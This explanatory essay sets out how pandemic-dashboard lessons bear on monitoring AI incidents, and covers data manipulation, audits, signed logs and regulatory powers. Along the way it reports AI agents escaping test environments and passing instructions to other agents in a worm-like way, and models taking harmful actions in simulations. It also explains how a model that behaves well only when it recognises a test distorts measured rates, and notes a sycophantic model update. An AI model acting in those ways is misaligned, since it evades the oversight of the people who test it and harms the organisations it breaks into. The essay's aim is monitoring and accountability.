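Providers would prefer to know about rare behaviour before it happens. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how likely it is in real use from a much smaller test. Every query has some probability of producing a given harmful response. For most queries it is practically zero, so the danger comes from the few with the highest probabilities. The researchers measured these probabilities for a sample of queries, observed how the highest values grew as the sample got larger, and extended the pattern to the number of queries expected in real use.

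An invented example shows how quickly the risk can grow as queries increase. Suppose the riskiest of 100 test queries produces a harmful reply once in 9 million tries, the riskiest of 1,000 once in about 160,000, and the riskiest of 10,000 once in about 8,000. If *p* is the highest probability in each set, −ln *p* falls from 16 to 12 to 9, or by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries. Two more such steps would bring it to about 5.1, so the provider should expect the riskiest of a million queries to produce the harmful reply about once in 160 tries. A tester who asked each of the 10,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no harmful reply. The provider can calculate the probability of a specific harmful text from the model, even when it is tiny, without waiting for the text to appear.

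Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict behaviours such as help with dangerous chemistry at up to 1,000 times the number of queries they had tested. This is much more informative than the rule of three, which uses only the fact that nothing happened. But the forecast covers only the behaviour the tester has defined, and it holds only if the test queries resemble the real ones. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its bounds, so a forecast based on its earlier tests would have left out the situation that caused the trouble.

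How often a model acts harmfully also depends on the software around it. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Anthropic rebuilt its most serious incident as a simulation, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs and two newer models did so in about 30 percent. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The ranking of the models is probably more reliable than the rates.

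### The first cases of an epidemic

New epidemics also begin with a handful of cases. In December 2019, doctors in Wuhan noticed a few patients with an unusual pneumonia. They had no baseline or threshold for it, and the Johns Hopkins map did not exist until there were about 500 known cases. Even for a familiar disease, one case can be enough for public health agencies to start an investigation, as with paralytic polio in a country that had eliminated it.

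Infections and AI failures can both be rare at first, but infections often multiply in a way that most AI failures don't. If five infections double every week, there are 80 after four weeks and 1,280 after eight, and the growing count soon makes up for the sparse early data. Most AI failures don't cause further failures. A chatbot's dangerous answer to one patient doesn't make its answer to the next more dangerous, so the count may stay low however long monitoring continues.

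The agents at OpenAI were an exception. Those that had found a way onto the internet left instructions for the others, and more agents then did the same. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, argues that agents passing instructions through email or shared documents would have the ingredients of a computer worm. Counts of such a failure would grow like an epidemic, and an alarm could detect the growth if somebody were counting the right thing. The alarm would have to be faster than Austin's dashboard, which used a seven-day average, because the agents regained internet access on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face three days later.

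## Signals shaped by people, companies and models

People could influence pandemic data, even though the virus itself couldn't react to a dashboard. Governments and hospitals read the dashboards, and some had a lot to gain from the numbers. The second objection to a dashboard for AI systems is that people, companies and models can influence its data, but the objection wrongly assumes that pandemic data was free of such influence.

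### Deaths that governments left out

*Manipulation of information in times of crisis* (Karlinsky and Shayo, 2026) estimates how many COVID-19 deaths 134 countries failed to report. The countries reported 5.08 million deaths for 2020 and 2021, but the researchers put the true number at 12.47 million. They found that 45 to 55 percent of governments misreported deaths, and that limited capacity to diagnose and record them can't explain most of the gap. The misreporting made the crisis look milder. It was greater where governments faced few social and institutional constraints, in countries that held elections in those years, and in countries with a communist past.

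The estimate relies on excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above what is expected in normal times. According to Gizmodo's *Roughly Half the World's Governments Underestimated Covid Deaths by the Millions*, local journalists obtained some of the figures through freedom of information laws. The expected number is also an estimate, so the total is very uncertain, but an error in the expected number is unlikely to account for a gap of seven million deaths.

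Russia provides the clearest evidence of motive. Vladimir Putin had planned a referendum for April 2020 that would allow him to run for president again, but the pandemic delayed it until the week ending 1 July, and the epidemic had to look under control by then. In *Encouraged to Cheat?*, Kofanov, Kozlov and colleagues (2022) asked whether governors who depended most on the Kremlin's goodwill reported fewer deaths. In 43 of the 85 regions they studied, the governor's next election was due by 2022. The election calendar goes back to the 1990s, so it should be unrelated to how the virus spread.

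In the three months before the referendum, excess deaths exceeded official COVID-19 deaths in 81 regions. At the same level of excess mortality, regions whose governors faced an election by 2022 reported lower COVID-19 mortality, by an amount equal to 61 percent of the average. Excess mortality was about the same in both groups of regions, so better containment of the virus does not by itself explain the difference. The authorities also held back the all-cause figures for May until after the referendum.

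New York State's case is less clear. The New York State Comptroller's *Use, Collection, and Reporting of Infection Control Data (Follow-Up)* (2023) found that the state's health department had failed to account for about 4,100 deaths between April 2020 and February 2021. At one point the department understated nursing home deaths by as much as half. The auditors concluded that it had shaped its presentation to match the account favoured by Andrew Cuomo, then the governor. But according to WBFO's *State comptroller confirms under reporting of pandemic nursing home deaths* (2022), they did not determine how much of the error came from poor early data and how much from a later, deliberate decision.

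Hospitals in Germany also had a financial incentive to underreport their free intensive care beds, because whether they received compensation payments depended partly on the share of beds that were free. *Bundesrechnungshof rechnet nach* (2021), a commentary on a report by the federal auditors, quotes a letter of January 2021 in which the Robert Koch Institute suspected some hospitals of reporting fewer beds than they had. The letter doesn't prove that any particular hospital did so. A hospital with 14 patients and 20 beds has 30 percent of its beds free. If it reports only 18 beds, the share falls to 22 percent and the hospital looks closer to its limit.

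Some American states withdrew data. Barone describes how, by September 2021, Georgia had stopped publishing figures on prisons and long-term care homes, and Florida had dropped its detailed reports on children in hospital. A state representative and several news organisations sued Florida to get the reports back. Nebraska removed its county figures and cited a privacy law. The law existed, but dashboard readers could not tell whether privacy was the main reason.

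### Seven similar days in Russia

*Underdispersion* (Kobak, 2022) presents a test for manipulation in daily figures. It uses the Poisson distribution, which the previous section applied to rare events. If deaths occur independently, the variance of the daily count (the average squared distance from the mean) should equal the mean. In real epidemics the variance is usually higher, because infections cluster and offices report fewer deaths at weekends, so a variance far below the mean is suspicious.

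In the first week of September 2021, Russia reported daily deaths of 792, 795, 790, 798, 799, 796 and 793. The mean was 794.7, so the variance should have been at least about 795, but it was 10.6. Kobak generated a million sets of random counts with the same mean, and only seven varied as little as the Russian figures. The American figures for the same week had a variance of more than 130,000.

Kobak then applied the test to 237 countries and territories over 100 weeks. To avoid false alarms from so many tests, he flagged a country only if at least 15 weeks, or four in a row, looked suspicious. Chance would produce that pattern in about one country in 1,400. The test flagged 17 countries for their death counts and three more for their case counts. A version for weekly totals also flagged Nicaragua, which had reported exactly one death a week since the start of 2021. The test flagged the eight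 countries with the highest ratio of excess deaths to reported deaths, but not the next two.

Kobak calls the result a red flag, not proof. A laboratory working at full capacity could report the same number of cases every day, although that would hardly explain a constant number of deaths. Officials might also spread a backlog evenly over several days without meaning to deceive anyone. But he thinks deliberate tampering is the most likely explanation for most of the patterns.

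The test is better at finding invented numbers than missing ones. Suppose true deaths follow a Poisson distribution with a mean of 800 a day, and an official secretly drops each death with a probability of one half. The remaining deaths have a mean and variance of 400, so the test finds nothing unusual. It flagged none of the 60 American health jurisdictions, but the missing nursing home deaths in New York show that passing the test doesn't guarantee much.

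The same test could apply to an AI provider's daily figures. If a provider finds about 200 minor failures a day in a random sample of sessions, chance alone should move the count by about 14 in either direction on a typical day. If every count in a week fell between 197 and 203, that would need an explanation. Daily counts of severe incidents, which may occur once a month or less, vary too little to test.

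### Attackers who move elsewhere

Russian officials could change the cause of death on a certificate, but the deaths still eventually appeared in the all-cause figures. With AI, however, some of what a dashboard measures can react to being measured. An attacker who loses an account may open another, switch to a different provider or run an open-weight model that no provider can observe.

A fall in detected misuse is hard to interpret because a provider's chart can't show how much of the misuse has stopped and how much has moved elsewhere. Suppose a provider closes a thousand accounts and the number of harmful conversations it detects falls by 80 percent, from 50,000 a month to 10,000. If 30,000 of the missing conversations now take place on other services, total misuse has fallen by only 20 percent. The provider has still made its own service safer, and moving takes attackers time and money.

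Attackers have many AI systems to choose from. Matias and Zhang report that by early 2026 developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments. A monitoring team can compare its figures with those of other providers and with harm that victims report, such as break-ins. If detected misuse falls sharply but break-ins by the same methods don't, the attackers have probably switched to another system.

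### The flood of reports at curl

Databases that accept reports from the public also have to deal with false ones, as has happened in software security. The developers of curl, an open-source program that transfers data over the internet, used to pay people who found security flaws in it. AI tools made it easy to write a convincing report about a flaw that did not exist. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, recalls that junk reports became so frequent during 2025 and early 2026 that the project ended the payments on 1 February.

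LWN, a news site about open-source software, reported from one of his talks that he had tried milder measures first. A new form required people to disclose any use of AI, but they stopped answering honestly after the first few reports. Banning a reporter failed because the same person could return with a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough.

After curl returned to HackerOne, a platform for security reports, in March 2026, Stenberg found that the junk had largely disappeared while the number of reports kept rising. In a May post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate and twice the 2025 rate. That was more than one a day, and most were detailed and credible. If checking a report takes half a working day, seven a week take one person three and a half days, not including time spent on fixes.

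We can't tell how much of the improvement came from ending the payments, because curl also changed platforms and AI tools got better at finding real flaws. But a chart of the number of reports would have been misleading in both periods, because a rise wouldn't have meant that curl had become less secure. The number rose in 2025 partly because people sent in more worthless reports, and in 2026 because they found more real flaws, many of which had presumably been in the code for years.

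The same flood of reports would be harder for the editors of an AI incident database to handle. Curl's developers can run the program to see whether a reported flaw exists, but an editor who receives a screenshot of a dangerous chatbot reply usually can't check whether the chatbot wrote it. Accepting every report would let a few people with a text generator create an apparent trend, while investigating every report would leave real cases waiting behind false ones.

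### What companies choose to disclose

Companies have more reason to omit incidents than to invent them. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues described a lack of incentives to report incidents and said much of the relevant information is proprietary. A published report can also become evidence in a lawsuit or prompt an investigation. If a company searches its records and discloses 40 cases of dangerous medical advice, a lawyer can cite all 40, while a competitor that never searched has nothing to disclose.

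Some gaps in the data companies share are unavoidable. According to the literature that Rao and colleagues reviewed, activity logs may contain personal data, which a company can't legally share without consent, and privacy promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. An outsider who sees a gap in the figures has the same difficulty as a Nebraskan looking for county data, since those withholding the figures can have a legitimate reason to do so and also benefit from it.

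Even an honest company will respond to how others judge it. The workshop participants raised Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. Suppose a regulator ranks companies by their number of serious incidents. Staff then have a reason to classify borderline cases as minor. A company with 30 clear cases and 20 borderline ones can report any number from 30 to 50 without saying anything false, so it could appear to improve by 40 percent just by reclassifying the borderline cases.

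Matias and Zhang recommend strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest in incident reporting. These would help with the borderline cases, because someone not responsible for the company's results could classify them. Russia's governors, by contrast, reported deaths to a government that would decide their careers, so they had an interest in keeping the reported number low.

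### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a virus, an AI model may change its behaviour when it recognises a test. According to studies that Rao and colleagues reviewed, a model could appear cooperative while someone is watching and act differently when it is unlikely to be caught.

A short calculation shows how this could distort a trend. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *q* of tasks when it doesn't suspect a test, and never misbehaves when it does. If it recognises a share *r* of the tests, testers will measure

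measured rate = (1 − *r*) × *q*

A model might misbehave 2 percent of the time, except in tests it recognises, where it always behaves well. If it recognises half the tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 1 percent. If the next version recognises 90 percent of the tests and otherwise behaves the same, the measured rate falls to 0.2 percent. The dashboard would show a fivefold improvement in safety, even though the model had only become better at recognising tests.

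Tests can also overstate the danger. In Anthropic's simulation of its most serious incident, the two newer models acted harmfully only after recognising the simulation, and they might have refused in a real system. But a model can also wrongly believe it is in a simulation, as happened in the original incident, when a model mistook real systems for simulated ones.

Matias and Zhang add that models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results, have an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. They think science lacks reliable methods for minimising this. Comparing test results with real use would at least help to reveal the problem. If a model misbehaves in 0.2 percent of tests but in 2 percent of randomly chosen real sessions with similar tasks, a dashboard that shows the first figure should show the second beside it.

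### Signed logs and agent identifiers

Authentication can narrow down who could have changed a record and when, though it can't solve these problems. An ordinary log is easy to edit, but in a signed log, each entry contains a short fingerprint calculated from the text of the entry before it. Changing a single character of that text changes the fingerprint. If an employee later deletes entry 500, the fingerprint in entry 501 no longer matches the entry before it.

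The company could recalculate every entry from 501 onwards to hide the deletion. To prevent this, it can sign the latest fingerprint every hour and send it to a regulator. A rewritten log would not match the fingerprints the regulator already holds. This also protects privacy fairly well, because the regulator receives only fingerprints and needs to see the conversations only if it investigates.

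A signed log provides no evidence about events that nobody recorded. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging as one of the obstacles to monitoring, because an AI system's parts often run on many computers owned by different companies. For example, the model's provider may have a perfect record of an agent's commands, while the shop where the agent placed an order has no record that the customer was a machine.

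Agent identifiers are meant to connect such records. An agent would present its identifying code whenever it deals with another system, so the shop could report a faulty order and the provider could find the session behind it. One proposal that Rao and colleagues cite would add credentials for agents to OAuth 2.0, the industry-standard protocol for authorisation. Identifiers are not yet standardised, and attackers have good reason to avoid using them. Watermarks, which mark text as machine-written, are no substitute because hostile users may easily remove them.

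Identifiers also make people easier to trace, even if they contain no names. Suppose a public incident report records that agent 7F3A booked the wrong flight from Oslo to Lima at 14:32. Someone at the airline could find the passenger and connect that person to every other report about agent 7F3A. Changing the identifier for each task would limit this, but would make it harder to notice that the same agent had caused ten incidents. A regulator could hold the key that links the identifiers, but it would then have a record that many people would not want any government to have.

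| Who can shape the signal | What authentication can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Which account or agent sent a request | Who was using the account, and where they went after losing it |
| People who report incidents | Who submitted the report; if the provider signs transcripts, that the chatbot wrote the reply | Whether the reporter provoked the reply on purpose, and whether anyone came to harm |
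| Companies | That the company issued a figure on a certain date and has not changed it since | How hard it searched, and what it left out |
| Models | Which model version produced an output | Whether the model would have acted the same way outside a test |

Signed transcripts would probably be the most useful of these for public databases, because an editor could reject a forged screenshot in seconds and have more time to check whether genuine replies had hurt anyone.

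### How a blog post became a study

A correctly attributed claim can still be weak. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database wrote in a blog post that "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Abraham and colleagues present this as a warning about their own field. They describe the post as informal, and see the fact that it was called a study as a sign of how much the public wants such verdicts.

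Other outlets repeated the claim. TechCentral.ie's *Deepfake fraud is increasingly widespread, according to study* (2026) attributed it to "a study by the AI Incident Database" and said the problem had gone industrial. A reader could have confirmed that the database published the post and that the newspaper reported it, without learning how common deepfake fraud is. A database built from news coverage can show that a kind of fraud exists and how it works, but not what share of fraud it makes up.

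The claim may well be true, since complaints about related scams have been rising, but each repetition looks like new evidence. A monitor that collects news can pick up an article about the post and record it as a further sign of the trend. The OECD's monitor has entries of this general kind, such as *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026), which describes large-scale fraud worldwide. Its summary is marked as AI-generated and appears under a notice that the information does not represent the organisation's official views. Such labels are useful, but they are easily lost when somebody copies the number into a chart.

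A person's seniority doesn't make their claims reliable either. In February 2020, when the Johns Hopkins map kept crashing because it had too many visitors, a senior official at the US Department of Homeland Security falsely claimed from their own Twitter account that the university had censored it. A dashboard can limit this kind of damage by recording the original source of each claim and what that source measured, and by counting ten articles based on one blog post as a single piece of evidence.

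### Records that are hard to fake together

The pandemic cases came to light mostly because someone compared the official figure with a record kept for another purpose. Kofanov and colleagues explain why all-cause death counts are hard to falsify in Russia. Registering a death has legal consequences, and relatives would notice a missing registration at once. The cause of death rarely has such consequences, so families pay less attention to it.

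Where even that record was missing or doubtful, researchers found others. Colleagues and relatives of Russian medical workers compiled an online memorial list, which showed far more deaths among health workers than the government's occasional reports. Stanford SCCEI's *Elite Death Notices Expose the Hidden Toll of China’s Zero-COVID Exit* describes a study that used death notices for social elites to estimate national deaths after China's government abruptly lifted its restrictions in December 2022. Elites are older than the general population, so the researchers could not simply apply the elite death rate to everyone. But to hide the wave, officials would have had to suppress the notices as well as the statistics.

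For AI, a provider's usage records, a customer's complaints and a bank's refunds to fraud victims could likewise help guard against faked data. They are hard to fake together because different organisations keep them for different reasons. They provide little protection if one company controls all three.

COVID-19 killed so many people that it showed up in counts of deaths from all causes. If a country normally records 10,000 deaths a month, with a standard deviation of 300, another 2,000 would stand out clearly even if every death certificate gave a false cause. A hundred deaths from dangerous chatbot advice would be indistinguishable from normal variation. General statistics can therefore reveal a very large harm that someone has tried to conceal, but detecting most AI incidents known so far would require more specific records, such as complaints about one product.

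### Random audits and insiders

An auditor can check whether a company's figures are complete by drawing records at random. If the company has wrongly left out a share *h* of the cases it should have reported, and the auditor examines *n* randomly chosen cases, the chance of finding at least one omission is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

Suppose a company detected 1,000 failures and reported 900. An auditor who checks 30 of the 1,000 at random has about a 96 percent chance of finding an omission. The sample is small enough to check every quarter, and because it is random, the company can't prepare only the records it wants the auditor to see. If the company had left out only one of the 1,000 failures, the chance would fall to 3 percent.

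The audit works only if the auditor draws from the complete list, so signed logs are valuable here. If the company deleted the 100 cases before the audit, the remaining 900 would match its report. Auditors may need more than logs. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without it failed.

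Random checks are very unlikely to find a single severe incident among a billion sessions. An employee who knows about the incident can tell an investigator where to look, but only if reporting it wouldn't ruin them. In Russia, people who published alternatives to the official COVID-19 figures risked a heavy fine or up to five years in prison. An employee of an AI company is more likely to fear losing their job or being sued. Confidential reporting, like NASA's scheme for aviation, and legal protection against retaliation would both lower the risk.

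Insiders can be mistaken, and some have grudges, so their reports should be investigated before they go on a chart. A signed log also helps the investigator. If an employee reports that an agent entered another company's systems on 3 May, the investigator can ask for that day's entries and check that nobody has altered them.

### Keeping alarm settings secret

Providers usually keep their thresholds for detecting misuse secret so that attackers can't stay just below them. They can still publish results, such as how many accounts they closed and how many alerts proved correct.

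As far as anyone knows, hospitals didn't distort their figures when Austin published its thresholds. They received no payment for being above or below 120 admissions a day. The German hospitals knew what share of free beds affected their compensation, and they supplied the bed counts themselves. Secret thresholds are most useful when the people who can influence a number gain from keeping it on one side of a limit. Secrecy doesn't help when a company sets its own limits, runs its own tests and decides what to publish, because the company already knows the limits.

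When a provider keeps its alert thresholds secret, outsiders can't tell whether it changed them for good reasons or to look better. If its alerts fall by half, there may be less misuse, or the provider may have raised the threshold. Distrust of official figures may also make people less cooperative. *Information Manipulation and Repression*, a study of 83 Russian regions, found that manipulated COVID-19 figures reduced people's compliance with the rules. Withholding a threshold is much less serious than falsifying death counts, and people in a democracy may react differently. But users who suspect that a company arranges its safety figures to look good may ignore an important warning.

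Providers can avoid part of this problem. A provider can tell a regulator its settings in confidence and also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the document that contains them. The document must also contain a long random code, or anyone could calculate the fingerprint of every plausible threshold until one matched. A year later, when the settings are out of use, the provider publishes the document. Anyone can then check it against the fingerprint and see whether the threshold changed in the month when the alerts fell by half.

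## From the screen to a decision

Even a number that is honestly reported and well corrected can prevent harm only if someone acts on it. To judge whether the pandemic dashboards led to action, it helps to distinguish viewing, use and effect. People viewed a dashboard if they opened the page, and used it if they consulted it while making a decision. It had an effect only if the decision, or the epidemic, turned out differently because of it. There is plenty of evidence of viewing and less of use, and effects are very hard to demonstrate.

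### Two million views in the Western Cape

By April 2020 Johns Hopkins was reporting more than a billion interactions a day with its dashboard, according to *Exploring Changes to the Actionability of COVID-19 Dashboards* (Barbazza, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021). Such totals count clicks and page loads, so one person can add dozens a day, and they don't measure whether visitors found what they needed. *How Well Do COVID-19 Information Dashboards Service Users' Information Needs* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared questions that people asked on Twitter with the contents of five popular dashboards. People wanted to know about vaccine development and the pandemic's effects on schools and businesses, which the dashboards mostly left out.

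The Western Cape, a South African province of about seven million people, is a better-documented case because officials surveyed the dashboard's visitors as well as counting views. *Evaluation of a public COVID-19 dashboard in the Western Cape, South Africa* (Ismail, Morden and colleagues, 2022) reports 2,248,456 views in the year after the launch on 30 April 2020, or about 6,160 a day. The software could not tell visitors apart, so a few thousand regulars could account for nearly all of the views. Views rose and fell with the epidemic, from a median of 3,469 a day between the first two waves to a second-wave daily high of 10,984 when cases peaked in January 2021.

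In May 2021 a pop-up on the dashboard invited visitors to answer 13 questions, and 794 people did. Of these, 76.4 percent said the dashboard had influenced their personal planning and behaviour. The figure probably overstates the influence on the public, because the pop-up could reach only people who were still visiting after a year, and those who valued the page were more likely to respond. Respondents could also answer only yes or no, so a yes could mean anything from choosing a quieter hour at the supermarket to cancelling a wedding. Ismail and colleagues worked for the provincial government that ran the dashboard, but they describe their methods openly enough for readers to see these limits.

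### What officials and hospitals did with them

Arleo and colleagues interviewed five experts, for 14 to 23 minutes each, to look for evidence that dashboards were used. Four had worked in the German health sector, and the fifth had volunteered as a modeller in Scotland. They had used dashboards to answer journalists, assist policy makers and run a hospital. A state epidemiologist recalled that policy makers who were considering school closures wanted to know how much children contributed to the spread. A clinician had watched the virus move through other countries because "you can calculate when it's coming".

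The same clinician gave the clearest example of a decision. His hospital's internal dashboard showed its free intensive care beds and ventilators, and the hospital used spare capacity to treat patients from other regions and even other countries. The number, the person reading it and the action are all easy to identify in this case, but the policy examples are vaguer. Most of the five also had unpublished, more detailed data, or worked with people who did, so the public dashboard may not have informed their advice. Arleo and colleagues call their evidence anecdotal.

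The timing of the Dutch government's dashboard is another reason not to give dashboards too much credit. The health minister proposed it in May 2020 to track the pandemic and inform policy decisions, and a test version went online on 5 June (Bos, Jansen and colleagues, 2021, *Development and Actionability of the Dutch COVID-19 Dashboard*). The government had imposed distancing rules and travel restrictions in March, and the first wave of deaths had ended by late May. Officials must have based their decisions during the first wave on other information.

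The Dutch dashboard grew from 10 indicators in July 2020 to 63 by the end of January 2021. Over that time its audience shifted from policy makers to the general public, and the ministry added a simpler home page and short news-like explanations. According to the dashboard's statement of purpose, political decisions would also take account of wider social and economic interests. But nearly four fifths of its indicators were epidemiological, and none covered social or economic impact or the care that other patients were missing. A minister weighing infections against lost schooling would have had to look elsewhere for data on schooling.

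### What it would take to show an effect

Measuring a dashboard's effect requires a comparison. For example, researchers could track restrictions and infections in similar cities that launched dashboards at different times for reasons unrelated to the epidemic. None of these studies made such a comparison, so none is convincing evidence that a dashboard changed a policy or prevented an infection. Nor do they show that dashboards had no effect, since the survey and interview results could have been the same whether or not the dashboards helped.

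The nearest thing to a measured effect is Fetzer and Graeber's study of England's lost test results, but the delayed data there were a list of people for contact tracers to call, not a public chart. Their result suggests that data are most valuable when they go straight to someone who has a specific job to do with them. The hospital with spare beds and Austin's task force both fit that description.

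### What seventeen experts looked for

Because the effects of dashboards are hard to measure, most research on them has asked experts which ones look useful. In the largest such study, *Features Constituting Actionable COVID-19 Dashboards*, Ivanković, Barbazza and colleagues (2021) assessed 158 public dashboards from 53 countries, in 22 languages, in July 2020. They called a dashboard actionable if it met a specific need for information and gave the right people the right information in time, in a form they could understand.

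Seventeen researchers who specialised in health care performance data each reviewed a share of the dashboards and scored them from 1 to 5. They then discussed their reasons and could change their scores, which they did for a quarter of the dashboards. Twenty received the top score. The panel agreed on seven features that these had in common:

- they knew their audience and what it needed to know
- they kept the amount of information manageable and put it in a sensible order
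- they stated their sources and methods clearly
- they showed trends together with the policy decisions of the time
- they gave figures for the reader's own area
- they broke the population down into relevant groups, for example by age or ethnicity
- they explained in a few words, with visual cues, what a trend meant

Of the 158 dashboards, only 45 stated their purpose and 23 their intended audience, and 39 gave no source for their data. Some technique for simplifying the data appeared on 104 dashboards, and 93 of these used colour-coding. Only 31 dashboards explained both the quality and the meaning of their data, and 76 explained neither, so a map could show a region in red without noting whether its count was complete.

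The seven features are sensible, but they summarise expert opinion. Ivanković and colleagues measured no outcomes, and they derived the features from the dashboards that the same panel had scored highest. They recommend a study with the dashboards' intended users. Experts also differ on whether a dashboard has a given feature. When Barbazza and colleagues applied the features to 26 Canadian dashboards, three experts scored each feature as present, somewhat present or absent, and before any discussion all three agreed on half of the items. With random scoring, all three would have agreed on about a ninth.

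The Canadian study compared the same dashboards in July and November 2020 and found that their makers had mainly improved the data and the software. The number that let readers customise the time trend rose from 4 to 10, and the number with figures for health regions rose from 10 to 15. But only 10 stated their purpose in each month, and the number that named an audience rose from 3 to 4. The number that showed intensive care capacity, the limit Austin built its whole system around, fell from 3 to 2.

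### Drawing the uncertainty

A decision maker also needs to know how far to trust a number. Tessema, Shahezian and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty displays in pandemic dashboards*, examined 69 Canadian dashboards in 2023 and found that 29 mentioned uncertainty, nearly always in words alone. One dashboard showed it on a chart and one gave a number. Readers of a typical note learned that the list might not include everyone tested, but not whether the count was 2 percent or 40 percent too low.

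The reviewers' agreement on the key items was poor, averaging 0.07 on the usual measure, Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. This is less alarming than it looks, because kappa can be near zero for a rare feature even when reviewers agree on most dashboards. Suppose two reviewers each find an uncertainty display on 2 of 33 dashboards, but pick different ones. They agree on 29 of the 33, or 88 percent, and kappa is still about zero. A more serious weakness is that the team used ChatGPT to extract the data for 30 of the dashboards, with a tool that may have missed interactive charts. People checked the results by hand and may still have missed a few uncertainty displays, but that would hardly change the conclusion that such displays were rare.

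Tessema and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. Designers may have feared confusing the public, common dashboard software does not easily support the more advanced displays, and health agencies are used to putting uncertainty in a disclaimer. The fear of confusion has some basis, since readers often misinterpret confidence intervals. Displays that show a probability as a count of concrete outcomes seem easier to understand.

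The health office in the section on corrections estimated 160 cases for the week, with a range of roughly 120 to 200. A chart could show this estimate as 20 dots, each standing for an equally likely value. If local hospitals would struggle above 180 cases, a single line at 160 would look safe, but about 3 of the 20 dots would lie above 180. An official could see at once that the chance of exceeding that level was about 15 percent. According to the formula for thresholds, acting would then be worthwhile if its benefit were more than about six times its cost.

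An AI dashboard would need such displays even more, because its estimates are rougher. For instance, the self-driving crash rate for 2025 depended on a rough estimate of mileage. Someone deciding whether to withdraw a permit couldn't see that from a chart that showed the rate as a single point.

### Somebody who may act

When dashboards did lead to action, a named authority had to respond to the number, had the legal power to act, and had measures prepared in advance. A dashboard's designer could not provide these arrangements. Austin had a task force and a list of measures for each stage. Germany's emergency brake went further by setting the indicator, its publisher, the limit and the restrictions in one law, so no official had to decide anything on the day.

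In the Netherlands, these roles were spread more widely. An Outbreak Management Team, coordinated by the national public health institute, advised the government, which worked with 25 "safety regions" that are legally responsible for regional disaster management. A dashboard can serve such a system well, but its users need different things. The national government needs to compare regions, while each region needs figures for its own towns, which the Dutch dashboard at first lacked.

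A warning can be wasted when one of these arrangements is missing, as happened with Lombardy's anomaly and OpenAI's alert in June 2026. Johns Hopkins had excellent data but no authority to close restaurants.

AI companies and their customers often have no measures prepared for when monitoring finds a problem. One participant in Rao and colleagues' workshops said it was unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". Rao and colleagues also cite research that found no central body to receive reports of serious flaws and no infrastructure for coordinating a response. Better monitoring software won't fix this. A company could begin by writing down who may halt a test or switch off a feature, including at night, and at what measurement they must do it.

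### When the urgency ended

Many of the pandemic dashboards were also temporary. The COVID Tracking Project, a largely volunteer effort that started at the *Atlantic* and collected figures from every American state, stopped on 7 March 2021, exactly a year after it began. Its organisers had always regarded the work as the federal government's job, and they judged that federal data had become good enough to replace their own. Johns Hopkins stopped collecting data on 10 March 2023. By then many states were reporting less often, and many people were testing themselves at home, so official counts did not include their results.

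American hospitals' legal duty to report COVID-19 admissions to the federal government also lapsed on 1 May 2024, and a new rule restored it only that November. For those six months, the national data depended on hospitals that chose to report.

Some dashboards ended with less notice. The City of Vancouver last updated its dashboard in August 2020, but the page was still online when Barbazza and colleagues returned in November, a month in which Canada's second wave reached about 8,000 cases a day. A visitor who missed the date could have mistaken the summer figures for current ones during a much larger wave. Other Canadian dashboards have since changed or disappeared, so Tessema and colleagues can no longer fully analyze the wording of the dashboards' warnings.

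Some interest in dashboards remained. The experts Arleo and colleagues interviewed now use them mostly for COVID-19 and slower-moving threats such as tuberculosis, West Nile virus and tick-borne diseases. Permanent public health offices work on these diseases.

An AI dashboard would face the same loss of interest, perhaps sooner. Public attention peaks after an incident and fades in the quiet months, but data from those months are needed as a baseline for detecting the next rise. A volunteer project or a single grant can start a dashboard quickly, but keeping it running for ten years requires an operator with a permanent budget and a legal duty to maintain it. The companies that supply the data also need a duty to keep doing so after the emergency ends.

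### What providers and governments can do

When an AI system runs on its provider's own computers, the provider can act first and fastest. It can close an account within minutes, switch off a feature such as web browsing, or replace a model with an earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o a few days after release because it had made the model excessively flattering. By the company's own account, its automated tests and early user trials had looked good, while some expert testers had felt something was slightly off. The fast response is encouraging, but the indicators had not shown the problem, and the company had discounted the testers' doubts.

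Each measure has its own drawbacks. Closing an account affects one customer, but withdrawing a model could interrupt thousands of businesses that have built products on it. A graded set of measures, like Austin's stages, lets a provider respond early to weak evidence, for example by limiting how fast an agent may act while staff check the records.

Governments have slower but broader powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers up to 3 percent of yearly sales. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can demand documents and testimony. These demands help it gather evidence for a possible lawsuit, but they don't require a company to change anything.

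### Two inquiries into the summer's break-ins

Both authorities are now using these powers, mainly because of the incidents in which AI agents left their test environments. In Europe, the AI Office began by questioning providers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said in October that it had asked them about security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient.

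As of 6 December the Commission had opened no formal case against OpenAI or Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wants to know whether the break-ins affected any organisations based in the EU.

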